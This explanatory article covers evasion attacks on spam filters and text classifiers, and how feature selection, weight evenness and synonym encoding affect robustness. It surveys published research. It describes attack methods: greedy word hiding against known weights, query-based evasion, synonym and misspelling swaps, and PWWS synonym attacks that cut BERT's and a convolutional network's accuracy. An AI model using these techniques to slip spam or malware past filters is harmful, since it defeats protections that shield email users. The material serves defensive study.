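# Feature reduction, evasion attacks and overfitting in adversarial classification

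## What are feature reduction and evasion?

Adversarial classification is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose inputs come partly from people trying to fool them, such as spam filters, malware detectors and fraud detection systems. Designers of these classifiers commonly use feature reduction, which means giving the classifier fewer measured properties of each input, either by discarding some or by combining many into a few. In an evasion attack, an opponent alters a malicious email, file or transaction so that the trained classifier labels it benign. Several studies have found that feature reduction makes evasion easier, and others have found the opposite.

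### A spam filter that adds up words

A feature is one measured property of an input. In a simple spam filter, each feature records whether an email contains a given word, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The filter has a weight for every word, adds up the weights of the words present, and labels the email spam if the total exceeds a fixed number called the decision threshold. A classifier that uses a weighted sum in this way is called a linear classifier. In *Adversarial Learning*, an early paper on attacking spam filters, Lowd and Meek (2005) write the rule as w·x > T, where x is the list of feature values, w the list of weights and T the threshold.

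Suppose the filter knows five words and has a threshold of 3.5:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| pills | 4 |
| cheap | 2 |
| offer | 1 |
| thanks | −1 |
| meeting | −3 |

An email containing "cheap", "pills" and "offer" scores 7, so the filter labels it spam. Apache SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, works similarly on a larger scale. It adds up the scores of all the rules that apply to an email and, by default, labels the email spam if the total is 5.0 or above, according to its documentation page *Adjusting Rule Scores*.

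A training algorithm looks for weights that separate spam from legitimate email in the training data, a collection of correctly labelled emails. Designers then measure the result on test data, which are labelled emails not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of correct labels on inputs that nobody has modified to evade the classifier. Security researchers often prefer a narrower figure, because a filter can catch all spam by blocking everything. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020), for instance, reports the fraction of spam caught when the filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate email.

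### Why practitioners drop features

Before their main spam experiment, Zhang and colleagues built a dictionary of more than 20,000 words from the first 5,000 emails of a public collection, then cut it to 500 words without a significant loss of accuracy. Such feature reduction is common, and *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives three general reasons for it: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the data.

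Discarding information can improve predictions by reducing overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur in new data. Suppose the word "Tuesday" occurs in four training emails and all four are spam. The training algorithm will probably give "Tuesday" a positive weight, and the filter will then do slightly worse on ordinary emails that mention Tuesday. One such word does little harm, but a dictionary of 20,000 words contains many rare ones. The problem is worse in genetics, where Guyon and Elisseeff describe datasets with fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 variables.

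Statisticians describe the trade-off in terms of bias and variance. If many filters were each trained on a different sample from the same stream of email, bias would be how wrong their predictions were on average, and variance would be how much the predictions differed from one filter to the next. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto split a classifier's expected error into these two parts and a third, the inherent unpredictability of the labels, which no classifier can remove. A five-word filter has high bias because five weights can't express much about email, but its weights barely change from one training set to another. A 20,000-word filter has low bias and high variance. As a model grows more complex, its error on the training data keeps falling, while its error on test data typically falls at first and then rises. Dropping features reduces variance but adds some bias.

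Reducing computation is a separate motive, and Zhang and colleagues rank it above accuracy because security systems have to process large amounts of data in real time. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, extend this motive to phones and embedded devices, where memory and power are limited. Using fewer features also makes a classifier easier to interpret, since an analyst can read through a list of fifty weighted words but cannot do much with twenty thousand. The motive matters because a designer who worries only about overfitting can limit it while keeping every feature, but one who needs to reduce computation has to measure fewer features.

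### Selecting features and combining them

Feature selection keeps some of the original features and discards the rest. Guyon and Elisseeff divide its methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

A filter method (unrelated to spam filters) scores the features before training, without using the classifier. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik use a simple one. They score each word by the absolute difference between its frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate email, then keep the *n* words with the highest scores. A word found in 30% of spam and 1% of legitimate email scores 0.29. Other filters use mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. This kind of ranking is fast and fairly resistant to overfitting, but it scores each feature on its own. Guyon and Elisseeff constructed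 a case in which two features are useless individually but separate the classes well when a non-linear classifier uses both.

Wrapper methods evaluate sets of features by training the classifier on them. In forward selection, the designer starts with no features, tries adding each candidate, keeps the one that gives the best accuracy, and repeats. Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes the least useful one at each step. Both require a lot of training. To choose 100 words out of 500 by forward selection, a designer has to evaluate 45,050 candidate sets (500 + 499 + … + 401), and getting a reliable estimate for each set can take several training runs. Testing every possible subset is infeasible at this size.

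Embedded methods select features during training. For example, the algorithm that trains a decision tree picks a feature to split the data on at each branch point, and the finished tree uses only the features it picked. The L1 penalty, described below, is another embedded method.

Principal component analysis also reduces the number of features, but it does so by building new ones, called components, rather than selecting from the existing ones. Each component is a weighted sum of all the original features. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a biology paper that uses the method, explains that the first component has the largest possible variance across the data, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as it can. A designer might keep the first fifty components and train on those. A word discarded by selection has no effect on an email's score, but after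 principal component analysis nearly every word can still affect the score through the components, and the system still has to check for all of them. Guyon and Elisseeff therefore recommend selection where measuring and storing the features takes substantial resources, and advise considering combinations where it does not.

### Regularisation and the three norms

Regularisation is a penalty on the classifier's weights during training. Instead of minimising the training error alone, the algorithm minimises

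training error + λ × (size of the weights),

where λ is a number the designer chooses. A large λ holds the weights down and makes it harder for the algorithm to fit accidents.

There are several ways to measure the size of a list of weights, and each is called a norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. For the weights 4 ("pills") and −3 ("meeting"), the L1 norm is 4 + 3 = 7, the L2 norm is √(16 + 9) = 5, and the L-infinity norm is 4.

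These penalties lead to quite different classifiers. Take two words, one strong and one weak, for which training with no penalty would give weights of 4 and 0.3. Suppose that moving either weight away from that value adds the square of the distance to the training error. With λ = 1 the best weights are:

| Penalty | Strong word | Weak word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.3 |
| L1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| L2, squared | 2 | 0.15 |
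| L-infinity | 3.5 | 0.3 |

Only the L1 penalty removes the weak word. Under L1, equal steps towards zero reduce the penalty by the same amount, however small the weight already is. Moving the weak word's weight from 0.3 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.3 and adds only 0.09 in error, so the weight becomes zero. Under the squared L2 penalty, the reduction shrinks as the weight approaches zero. Moving the weight from 0.01 to 0 would lower the penalty by 0.0001 and add about 0.006 in error, so the weight stays above zero.

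Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced L1 regularization for regression and noted that it tends to make some coefficients exactly zero. Ridge regression, which uses L2 regularization, never does this, as Ryan Tibshirani (2013) explains in *Modern regression 2*. The pairs of weights whose L1 norm stays within a given limit form a diamond with its corners on the axes, while for L2 they form a circle. The best permitted point often falls on a corner of the diamond, where one of the weights is zero. According to the textbook chapter *Lasso Regression and Elasticnet*, the number of corners grows with the number of features, which makes some zeros very likely.

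A classifier is sparse if most of its weights are zero. Zero weights save computation. For example, SpamAssassin does not run a rule whose score is 0, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*

The L-infinity penalty depends only on the largest weight, so the weak word in the table keeps its full weight of 0.3. Raising λ from 1 to 8 gives both words a weight of 0.15. Demontis and colleagues describe the same tendency in larger classifiers, where strong L-infinity regularisation pushes all the weights towards one small absolute value. They also relate the choice of norm to the kind of attacker a defender expects.

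### The attacker's problem

Evasion happens after training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. An evading spammer can change only the email, not the filter. In the word-presence filter, misspelling "cheap" as "che4p" turns a 1 into a 0, and inserting a word typical of legitimate email turns a 0 into a 1.

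Either change has a price. Lowd and Meek start from the email that makes the best sales pitch, the one the spammer would send if there were no filter. This is the attacker's ideal input. The attack cost is a number for how far a modified input departs from it, and theirs is a weighted sum:

c(x′, x) = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here x is the ideal input, x′ the modified one, and aᵢ the cost to the attacker of changing feature *i*. Obscuring the product's name would presumably hurt sales more than obscuring most other words, so its aᵢ is higher. The attacker wants to find the lowest-cost x′ that the classifier labels benign.

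In the five-word filter, the ideal email contains "cheap", "pills" and "offer". It scores 7 and has to get below 3.5. If every change costs 1, the lowest-cost attack is to misspell "pills", which brings the score to 3 at a cost of 1. But suppose the spammer sells pills, so misspelling that word costs 5, while misspelling "cheap" or "offer" costs 2 and adding a harmless word costs 1. The lowest-cost attack is then to add "meeting" and "thanks", which also brings the score to 3, at a cost of 2. The classifier is the same in both cases, so any measure of how hard it is to evade depends on the assumed costs. The usual measure is the hardness of evasion, which is the minimum attack cost averaged over all malicious inputs. When every change costs 1, as Zhang and colleagues assume for spam, this is the average number of words a spammer has to change.

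Li and Vorobeychik add two limits on the attacker. The cost budget is the most the attacker is willing to change the ideal email. If every evasion they find exceeds it, they send the ideal email unchanged, because a message altered that much would no longer serve its purpose. The query budget limits how many times the attacker can test an email against the filter, since each test may mean sending a real batch of spam.

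Lowd and Meek considered an attacker who does not know a filter's weights but can query it and has one email that passes. The attacker lists the differences between that email and the ideal one, then repeatedly tries to undo a difference, or to replace two differences with a single new one, and keeps any version that still passes. For linear classifiers with present-or-absent features, where every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek proved that the final email has at most twice the minimum number of differences from the ideal one. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker never needs to work out all the weights, which would be hard because even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

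Many experiments skip the queries and assume what the attacker knows. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained weights. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the first two, but not the weights or the training data. They can still collect similar emails, train a substitute, or surrogate, classifier and plan the attack against it. An email that only just passes the surrogate may fail against the real filter, so Biggio and colleagues have the attacker limit how much the email may change and look for the most benign score within that limit, rather than the smallest change that passes. Attackers rarely have perfect knowledge in practice, but NIST justifies studying this case because it tests a system against the worst case.

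Real attackers may not be this systematic. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had solved an optimisation problem. A minimum attack cost is therefore better read as a lower limit on the changes an attacker needs to make than as a forecast of what attackers will do.

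## Why can a classifier with fewer features be easier to evade?

Dropping features can reduce how much an attacker must change to evade a classifier, for two reasons. First, the dropped features no longer affect the score, so a spammer can leave suspicious words in an email if the filter doesn't check for them. Second, the decision depends on fewer features, so fewer changes are enough to reverse it. Li and Vorobeychik write that feature selection can "open the door" to evasion, particularly when a spammer can replace a word with a synonym or a misspelling.

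### Ten words or three

Suppose a filter counts how many of ten words an email contains and labels the email spam if the count is 4 or more. To get a spam email with eight of those words through, the spammer has to hide five, which brings the count down to 3. If the designer shortens the list to three words and lowers the threshold to 2, an email that contains all three gets through once the spammer hides two.

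Clean accuracy might not change. If every spam email in the test data contains eight of the ten words, including the three the designer kept, and no legitimate email contains more than one of the ten, both filters label every email correctly. A designer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose the shorter list because it needs less computation.

Both mechanisms operate here. After the spammer hides two words, six of the original ten are still in the email, and the ten-word filter would still label it spam. But each mechanism can occur alone. For example, if a spam email contains the seven dropped words and none of the three kept ones, the ten-word filter scores it 7, while the three-word filter scores it 0 and lets it through without the spammer changing anything. Testing would not reveal this weakness if spammers had not yet written such emails.

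Now suppose the designer keeps all ten words, but training gives three of them a weight of 1 and the other seven a weight of 0.05, with a threshold of 2. An email with eight of the words, including the three heavy ones, scores 3.25. Hiding two heavy words lowers the score to 1.25, so this filter is as easy to evade as the three-word one even though it checks all ten words. The designer can fix it by spreading the weight more evenly over the features it already has, whereas removing a blind spot requires measuring more features.

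### Hardness of evasion and weight evenness

In the notation of the previous section, the hardness of evasion is

H = mean of c(x\*, x) over all malicious inputs x,

where x\* is the lowest-cost version of x that gets through. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, already used the phrase when they asked whether combining several classifiers makes a security system harder to evade.

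For a linear filter with present-or-absent features, where every change counts as 1, x\* is easy to find. The attacker goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, hiding words that raise the spam score and adding words that lower it, until the score falls below the threshold. Against the ten-word filter, emails containing eight, six and four of the words need 5, 3 and 1 changes, so the hardness of evasion over those three emails is 3.

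With a non-linear classifier the attacker has to search for x\*, and a designer comparing hundreds of feature sets has to repeat the search for each of them. Weight evenness is a cheaper measure, since it requires only the weights of a linear classifier. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, used the share of the total weight that the *k* heaviest features carry:

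F(k) = (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|) / (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍ₙ₎|)

Here *n* is the number of features and the weights run from the largest absolute value to the smallest. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, condensed this into a single number:

E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

E is 1 when all the weights have the same absolute value, and 0 when one feature has all the weight. E is 0.64 for the five-word filter in the previous section, which has weights of 4, −3, 2, 1 and −1.

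The ten-word and three-word filters both have equal weights, so their evenness, E, is 1, although an email needs five changes to evade the first and only two to evade the second. Counting the seven dropped words as zero weights lowers E for the three-word filter to 0.22. A designer using evenness to compare feature sets of different sizes therefore has to count the dropped features too.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could use evenness as a proxy for hardness of evasion, which would have saved them from simulating attacks. They trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 distinct emails each and calculated both measures for every classifier. The correlation was almost zero, which surprised them, partly because it contradicted earlier work that two of them, Biggio and Roli, had co-written.

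They suggest this is because weight evenness takes no account of the data apart from the weights. In the ten-word filter, for example, a spammer has to hide five words if spam emails typically contain eight of them, but only one if they typically contain four. The weights, and therefore E, are the same in both cases. The formula also leaves out the threshold. Another possible reason is that the 200 classifiers, all trained in the same way, had similar evenness, so other differences between them could have hidden its effect. Zhang and colleagues report only the correlation, so it is hard to tell.

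### Early experiments with spam filters

The idea that a classifier should not rely heavily on a few features is older than both measures. In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Globerson and Roweis argued against giving too much weight to any single feature, partly because sensors can fail. An attacker who tampers with a feature causes much the same problem.

Kolcz and Teo applied the idea to spam filters. Training gives the largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate email, and a spammer can often guess which words those are. One of their remedies, called averaging, trains several linear classifiers on the same emails, each with a different random subset of the words, and averages their weights. Suppose "pills" and "cheap" usually occur together, and training on both gives them weights of 4 and 0.5. A classifier that has only "pills" might give it 4, and one that has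 only "cheap" might give it 3. The averages are then 2 and 1.5, so hiding "pills" in an email with both words lowers their combined score from 3.5 to 1.5, rather than from 4.5 to 0.5. The resulting filter is still a single linear classifier and takes no more computation to run.

Biggio and colleagues (2010) tested this method, which they identified as the existing random subspace method, alongside bagging. Bagging also averages several classifiers, but trains each on a random sample of the emails instead of a random subset of the words. They used 20,000 words as features and 40,000 emails from the public TREC 2007 collection, half for training and half for testing. The base classifiers were logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), two standard ways of training a linear classifier. For each type, they averaged 5, 10 and 20 classifiers and repeated the random choices five times.

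The detection rates here are the share of spam caught, averaged over settings at which the filter wrongly blocks between 0% and 10% of legitimate email. Without an attack, logistic regression caught 99.4% and the SVM 99.3%. Bagging raised both slightly, to as much as 99.7%. It also made the weights more even, raising their evenness from 0.309 to as much as 0.346 for logistic regression and from 0.233 to as much as 0.274 for the SVM. In every case, bagging made the filter more robust against an attacker who knew the weights. The random subspace method slightly helped logistic regression when it averaged 10 or 20 classifiers, but it never helped the SVM, even where it made the weights more even.

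The attacker's knowledge made a much larger difference. An attacker who knew the weights had to change fewer than 20 words per email to reduce the share of spam caught by logistic regression to 80%. An attacker with a partly scrambled ranking of the words had to change more than 60, and one who picked words at random had to change more than 400.

The same study contains a stronger test of evenness, on the SpamAssassin filter. Its developers adjust the weights of its rules by hand to make it more robust. Biggio and colleagues took the 549 rules that applied to at least one email in the collection and compared the hand-tuned weights with weights from the two training algorithms:

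| Weights | Evenness (E) | Spam caught, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin default | 0.601 | 97.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.200 | 98.4% |
| SVM | 0.147 | 98.3% |

Only nine of the rules separated spam from legitimate email very well. All nine used the output of a text classifier inside SpamAssassin, and the training algorithms probably put most of the weight on them. The default weights caught slightly less spam than the trained ones when there was no attack, but held up much better against an attacker who knew the weights. Since all three filters used the same rules, the difference can't come from one filter lacking features that another had. The difference disappeared when the attacker had only the scrambled ranking, and the trained weights did better than the defaults when the attacker picked rules at random. Spreading the weight over more rules therefore helps mainly against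 an attacker who knows which rules carry the most weight.

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) found a similar result in a later experiment on the same email collection, with 1,000 words. All the classifiers performed about equally well without an attack, but those with more uniform weights forced the attacker to change more words. These results do not necessarily conflict with the near-zero correlation, because Biggio and colleagues compared versions of a filter trained on the same emails and sometimes changed the evenness of its weights a great deal, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared classifiers trained on different small samples. Evenness is probably a reasonable goal when adjusting one filter, but a poor way to rank unrelated filters.

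Unlike these experiments, the one in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) varied the number of features. Biggio and his colleagues trained logistic regression and an SVM on 10,000 emails using the best 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words, then tested the eight resulting filters on the next 10,000 emails. The attacker knew the weights and could hide or add any word, up to a fixed number of changes per email.

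Without an attack, all eight filters performed very similarly, so a designer going by clean accuracy could have chosen any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the other seven at every attack strength.

But the number of words can't be the whole explanation, because the SVM with the same 20,000 words did worse. The gain was also small relative to the extra features. Every spam email got through after 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter. The largest word list was twenty times as long as the smallest, but the hardest filter to defeat completely needed at most about 1.7 times as many changes as the easiest. There is disagreement about whether a designer should count changes or compare them with the number of features.

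### People trying to get past a filter

All of these attackers were algorithms, and most knew the filter's weights. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) used human attackers instead. They recruited 265 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant completed at most two tasks, for a total of 482.

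In each task, participants had to rewrite one of ten spam or phishing emails to get it past a filter while staying close to the original. They had 20 attempts. After each attempt, they learned whether the filter had blocked the email and, if not, how many points it earned, with more points for fewer changes. Pay ranged from $1 to $5 depending on their best score. The filter used 500 words and was about 91% accurate on ordinary email. Participants did not know which words it used or how it weighted them.

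The ten emails differed in feature density, the fraction of an email's words that are among the filter's 500. Participants scored lower on the denser emails. Ke and colleagues estimate that raising the density by ten percentage points multiplies the odds of the filter blocking an attempt by about 2.2, after allowing for practice and for the random errors described below. They conclude that feature reduction can make evasion easier, because a filter with fewer words covers less of each email.

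That last step is an inference, since they never trained a smaller filter. All participants faced the same 500 words, and only the emails varied. The estimate draws on thousands of attempts but only ten emails, which may have differed in other ways, such as how strongly their words counted towards spam. The cost formula used for scoring adds up changes to features, so participants could apparently rewrite words outside the 500 without penalty. This alone would favour the less dense emails in the scores. The chance of being blocked is better evidence because it does not depend on the scoring.

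Ke and colleagues also tested the effect of noise by reversing the filter's decision 10% of the time in a randomly chosen part of the tasks. On a scale from 10 to 100, participants averaged 26.9 points without noise and 20.3 with it, and the share of blocked attempts rose from 77% to 82%. But a filter that reversed 10% of its decisions at random would also block about a tenth of the legitimate email it would otherwise deliver.

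Tests with a standard simulated attacker would not reveal the lasting effect of the noise. An attacker who knows the weights doesn't need feedback, and Lowd and Meek's query algorithm relies on truthful answers. The human participants had to work out how the filter behaved, and the reversed decisions misled them. A reversal on one attempt multiplied the odds that the filter would block the next by more than 20. Since the filter blocked most attempts anyway, most reversals probably let through a version it would otherwise have blocked, and the participant then built on that version as if it had worked. Each reversal also raised the odds of being blocked on all later attempts by a factor of about 1.5, which roughly cancelled the benefit of one attempt's practice.

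Motivation also mattered. Participants spent more time on the next attempt after their score improved, and less after several blocked attempts in a row, when more thought would presumably have helped most. Ke and colleagues later built a simulated attacker that averaged 29.9 points without noise and 20.8 with noise, close to the human results, but they first had to fit it to the participants' edits.

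It is unclear how well this carries over to real spammers. The participants were amateurs with 20 attempts and a few dollars at stake. Ke and colleagues assumed that spammers also work largely by hand, which is less safe to assume now that software can rewrite an email in seconds. A spammer who automates the attempts would not get discouraged, and could send the same email several times to average out the noise.

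## What changes when the attacker can swap one feature for another?

A spammer who wants to avoid the word "money" can write "cash" instead of deleting it. Li and Vorobeychik use the term feature cross-substitution for replacing one feature with another that serves the attacker's purpose about equally well. Their email examples are synonyms and altered spellings, such as "claerance" for "clearance" or a zero for the letter "o". They also give examples from Unix operating systems, which people often control by typing commands. The commands "less", "more" and "cat" all display a text file, and both "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" copy a file. If a detector has learned to recognise malicious scripts by one of these commands, the attacker can use an equivalent one.

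Counting changed features, as most of the experiments so far did, overstates how much a swap harms the attacker's message. A swap removes one word and adds another, so it counts as two changes while a deletion counts as one, even though the swap probably does less damage to the message.

### Two cost functions

Li and Vorobeychik compare Lowd and Meek's cost function, which they call distance-based, with an equivalence-based one of their own:

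Distance-based: c(x′, x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Equivalence-based: c(x′, x) = Σᵢ minⱼ aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ|, where *j* ranges over the members of Fᵢ for which xⱼ ⊕ x′ⱼ = 1

As before, x is the ideal email, x′ is the modified one, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i*. The sum runs over all features. Fᵢ is the equivalence class of feature *i*, the set containing *i* and the features an attacker can swap for it. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of two values is 1, so the condition holds for words the attacker has added or removed. A class in which nothing has changed adds nothing to the cost.

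Suppose "money" and "cash" form a class, every aᵢ is 1, and the ideal email contains "money" but not "cash". If the attacker swaps them, the distance-based cost is |0 − 1| + |1 − 0| = 2. In the equivalence-based sum, the term for each word is the smallest difference between its old value and the new value of either word. The old value of "money", 1, matches the new value of "cash", and the old value of "cash", 0, matches the new value of "money", so both terms are 0 and the total cost is 0.

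With "funds" as a third member of the class, and "meeting" in a class of its own, the costs of some other changes are:

| Change | Distance-based | Equivalence-based |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "money" | 1 | 1 |
| Replace "money" with "meeting" | 2 | 2 |
| Replace "money" with "cash" | 2 | 0 |
| Replace both "money" and "cash" with "funds" | 3 | 0 |

If every class has only one member, the two functions are identical.

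### Is a swap really free?

The Unix commands "cp" and "cat" are nearly interchangeable for copying a file. Both reproduce its contents, but only "cp" also copies the permission to run the file as a program, so an attacker who copied a program with "cat" would need an extra command. Word substitutions vary more in how much they hurt the attacker. A spammer loses very little by writing "cash" instead of "money", but readers may distrust an email full of misspellings.

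A reviewer of the original paper argued that after enough substitutions even gullible people would stop believing the message, and suggested a threshold or a non-linear cost function. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the cost budget and the choice of classes should account for this, and that how response rates depend on an email's content was still an open question.

If a swap costs 0, the cost budget doesn't limit how many swaps the attacker can make, so the only limit is the choice of classes. A small cost per swap would probably be more realistic for misspellings. At 0.2 each, for example, five misspellings would cost as much as deleting a word. The true cost of most swaps presumably lies between the values the two functions give.

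### Why feature selection makes swaps more useful

Suppose a filter has a threshold of 3.5 and gives "money" a weight of 3, "cash" 2 and "cheap" 2. An email containing "cheap" and "money" scores 5. If the spammer replaces "money" with "cash", it scores 4 and the filter still blocks it. If the designer drops "cash" as a feature and the other weights stay the same, the same swap lowers the score to 2, and the email gets through while still making the same offer.

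Feature selection tends to create gaps like this. Methods that evaluate features together, such as forward selection or the L1 penalty, often keep one of several correlated features and discard the rest, because the others add little to the first. If "money" and "cash" usually occur in the same spam emails, a designer can drop "cash" with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Ranking words one at a time would keep both, but it discards substitutes that were rare in the training data. If "che4p" occurred in 0.1% of spam and no legitimate email, its score would be only 0.001, so it would probably not be selected, even though a spammer could start using it the next day.

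The risk grows as the designer keeps fewer features and as the classes get larger. Another reviewer of Li and Vorobeychik's paper pointed out that both changes make a kept word more likely to have a discarded substitute.

### Attack costs on Enron email

To measure how much swaps help, Li and Vorobeychik simulated attacks on spam filters trained on the Enron collection of email from the former energy company's employees. They put words in the same class if they differed by no more than a set number of letters. The attacker used a version of Lowd and Meek's query algorithm, which starts from a legitimate email and tries to undo its differences from the attacker's ideal email. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes a later version in which the attacker leaves alone any differences that amount to a swap within a class, since undoing them would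 save nothing.

Attack costs were significantly lower under the equivalence-based function than under the distance-based one, and the gap widened as the classes grew. An attacker with a fixed cost budget can therefore evade the filter more often. In the 2018 paper, test error on Enron rose as the permitted difference between words grew from two letters to three and then four, for naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier), two kinds of SVM and a neural network.

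In their reply to the reviewers, Li and Vorobeychik acknowledged that the effect was smaller when words could differ by only one or two letters. It was most noticeable with a cost budget of 5, because a much smaller budget was too little for an effective attack under either function and a large one was enough under both.

The results for larger classes need some caution, because counting changed letters also groups unrelated words. Two changed letters turn "cash" into "wish", and a limit of four puts every four-letter word in the same class. An attacker could make such swaps without penalty, but the resulting message would be nonsense. Li and Vorobeychik present letter substitution as an illustration of the general idea, not a full study of substitution attacks, and their experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

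### One feature for each class

Li and Vorobeychik's simplest remedy is equivalence-based classification. The designer sorts the features into equivalence classes and trains the classifier on one combined feature per class. With present-or-absent features, the combined feature is 1 if the email contains any member of the class. With word frequencies, it is the sum of the members' frequencies. If "money", "cash" and "funds" share a combined feature, swapping one for another doesn't change the score, so the spammer has to make changes that do some damage to the message.

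This is a form of feature reduction, since three words become one feature. But the filter still uses every word, so a filter with 1,000 combined features could be much harder to evade by swapping words than one with 1,000 selected words.

Li and Vorobeychik compared equivalence-based classification with an ordinary SVM and with two versions of an existing defence that accounts for the attacker's response during training. On Enron, it often had significantly lower error under attack than both versions of that defence. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, a collection that mixes spam with messages from a linguistics mailing list, although even the ordinary SVM had fairly low error there. A game-based training method from the same paper beat it on every dataset. The 2018 paper has no section on equivalence-based classification.

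Li and Vorobeychik conclude that the method's success depends on the data. One possible reason is that merging words loses information. Suppose "cash" occurs in 30% of spam and 1% of legitimate email, while "funds" occurs in 2% of spam and 25% of legitimate email. Both words are useful because their frequencies differ between the two classes, by 29 and 23 percentage points. If no email contains both, the combined feature occurs in 32% of spam and 26% of legitimate email, a difference of only 6 points.

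Merging misspellings has a similar drawback. Hardly any legitimate sender writes "che4p", so the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than "cheap" is. A filter that treats the two as one word stops the spammer from benefiting from the misspelling, but it also discards evidence that someone is trying to evade it.

The designer groups equivalent features into classes, but the attacker can still use any substitute the designer missed. Larger classes miss fewer substitutes but merge more words that should stay separate.

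A clear rule for which words the attacker can swap may not sort them into clear classes. "Cash" and "cast" differ by one letter, and so do "cast" and "cost", but "cash" and "cost" differ by two. If the rule allows one changed letter, the designer must either put all three words in one class or separate a pair that the attacker can swap.

### Synonym attacks on neural networks

Neural text classifiers usually take in every word of a message, so an attacker can't rely on the designer having left a substitute word out of the feature set. Swaps still work against them because replacing a word with one that means the same to a reader can change the network's output considerably.

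Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, tested several networks against three synonym attacks. One of the attacks, probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), gives each word a score that combines how much the network's confidence in the correct label drops when the word is missing and how much it drops when the word's best synonym replaces it. The attack replaces the highest-scoring words first. A convolutional network, a type that looks for short patterns of words, labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 88.7% accuracy, which PWWS reduced to 4.4%. Adding attacked reviews to the training data raised its accuracy under attack to only 5.3%.

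Their defence, the synonym encoding method (SEM), works much like equivalence-based classification. It replaces every word in a group of synonyms with the same code before the text reaches the network. SEM finds synonyms using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that similar words are close together. For each word, it considers up to ten of the nearest words within a fixed distance.

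SEM works through the dictionary from the most common word to the least common. A word without a code takes the code of its nearest synonym that already has one. If no synonym has one, the word becomes its own code. Any of its synonyms that still lack a code then get the same one. The order matters, as in the "cash", "cast" and "cost" example, because a word between two groups can join either or link them. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the dictionary, SEM protected the networks less well, though still better than normal training did.

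On the film reviews, the accuracy of the convolutional network and of BERT, a larger network that its developers had already trained on a great deal of text, was:

| Network | Training | No attack | PWWS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Normal | 88.7% | 4.4% |
| Convolutional | SEM | 86.8% | 71.1% |
| BERT | Normal | 92.3% | 40.7% |
| BERT | SEM | 89.5% | 89.3% |

Merging synonyms with SEM lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points across four networks and three datasets. Wang and colleagues offer a second, weaker piece of evidence that the lost distinctions hardly matter: replacing a random 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary ones lowered a network's accuracy by only 2.4 points. It is weaker because random replacements mostly hit words that carry little information about the topic, whereas merging affects every occurrence of the words in a group.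 Even the direct measurements may not apply to spam filters, where blocking an extra 1% of legitimate email would be a serious problem.

The tests also gave SEM an advantage, because the attacks and the defence took their synonyms from the same source, while real attackers can choose other words. Words with similar embeddings aren't always synonyms, either. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" can have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, so Wang and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to separate opposites. The 2022 paper *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* shows that some kinds of invalid substitution are hard to detect from embedding similarity. Some successful "synonym" attacks may therefore change the meaning of the text, in which case the network's new label isn't necessarily wrong.

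### How synonym encoding compares with newer defences

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compared SEM with other defences against attacks that draw on different sources of synonyms. PWWS used WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, a genetic algorithm used embeddings, and particle swarm optimisation (PSO) used HowNet, which describes words by basic units of meaning. For a convolutional network on the film reviews, the results were:

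| Defence | No attack | PWWS | Genetic | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| SEM | 87.6% | 62.2% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Interval bound propagation | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
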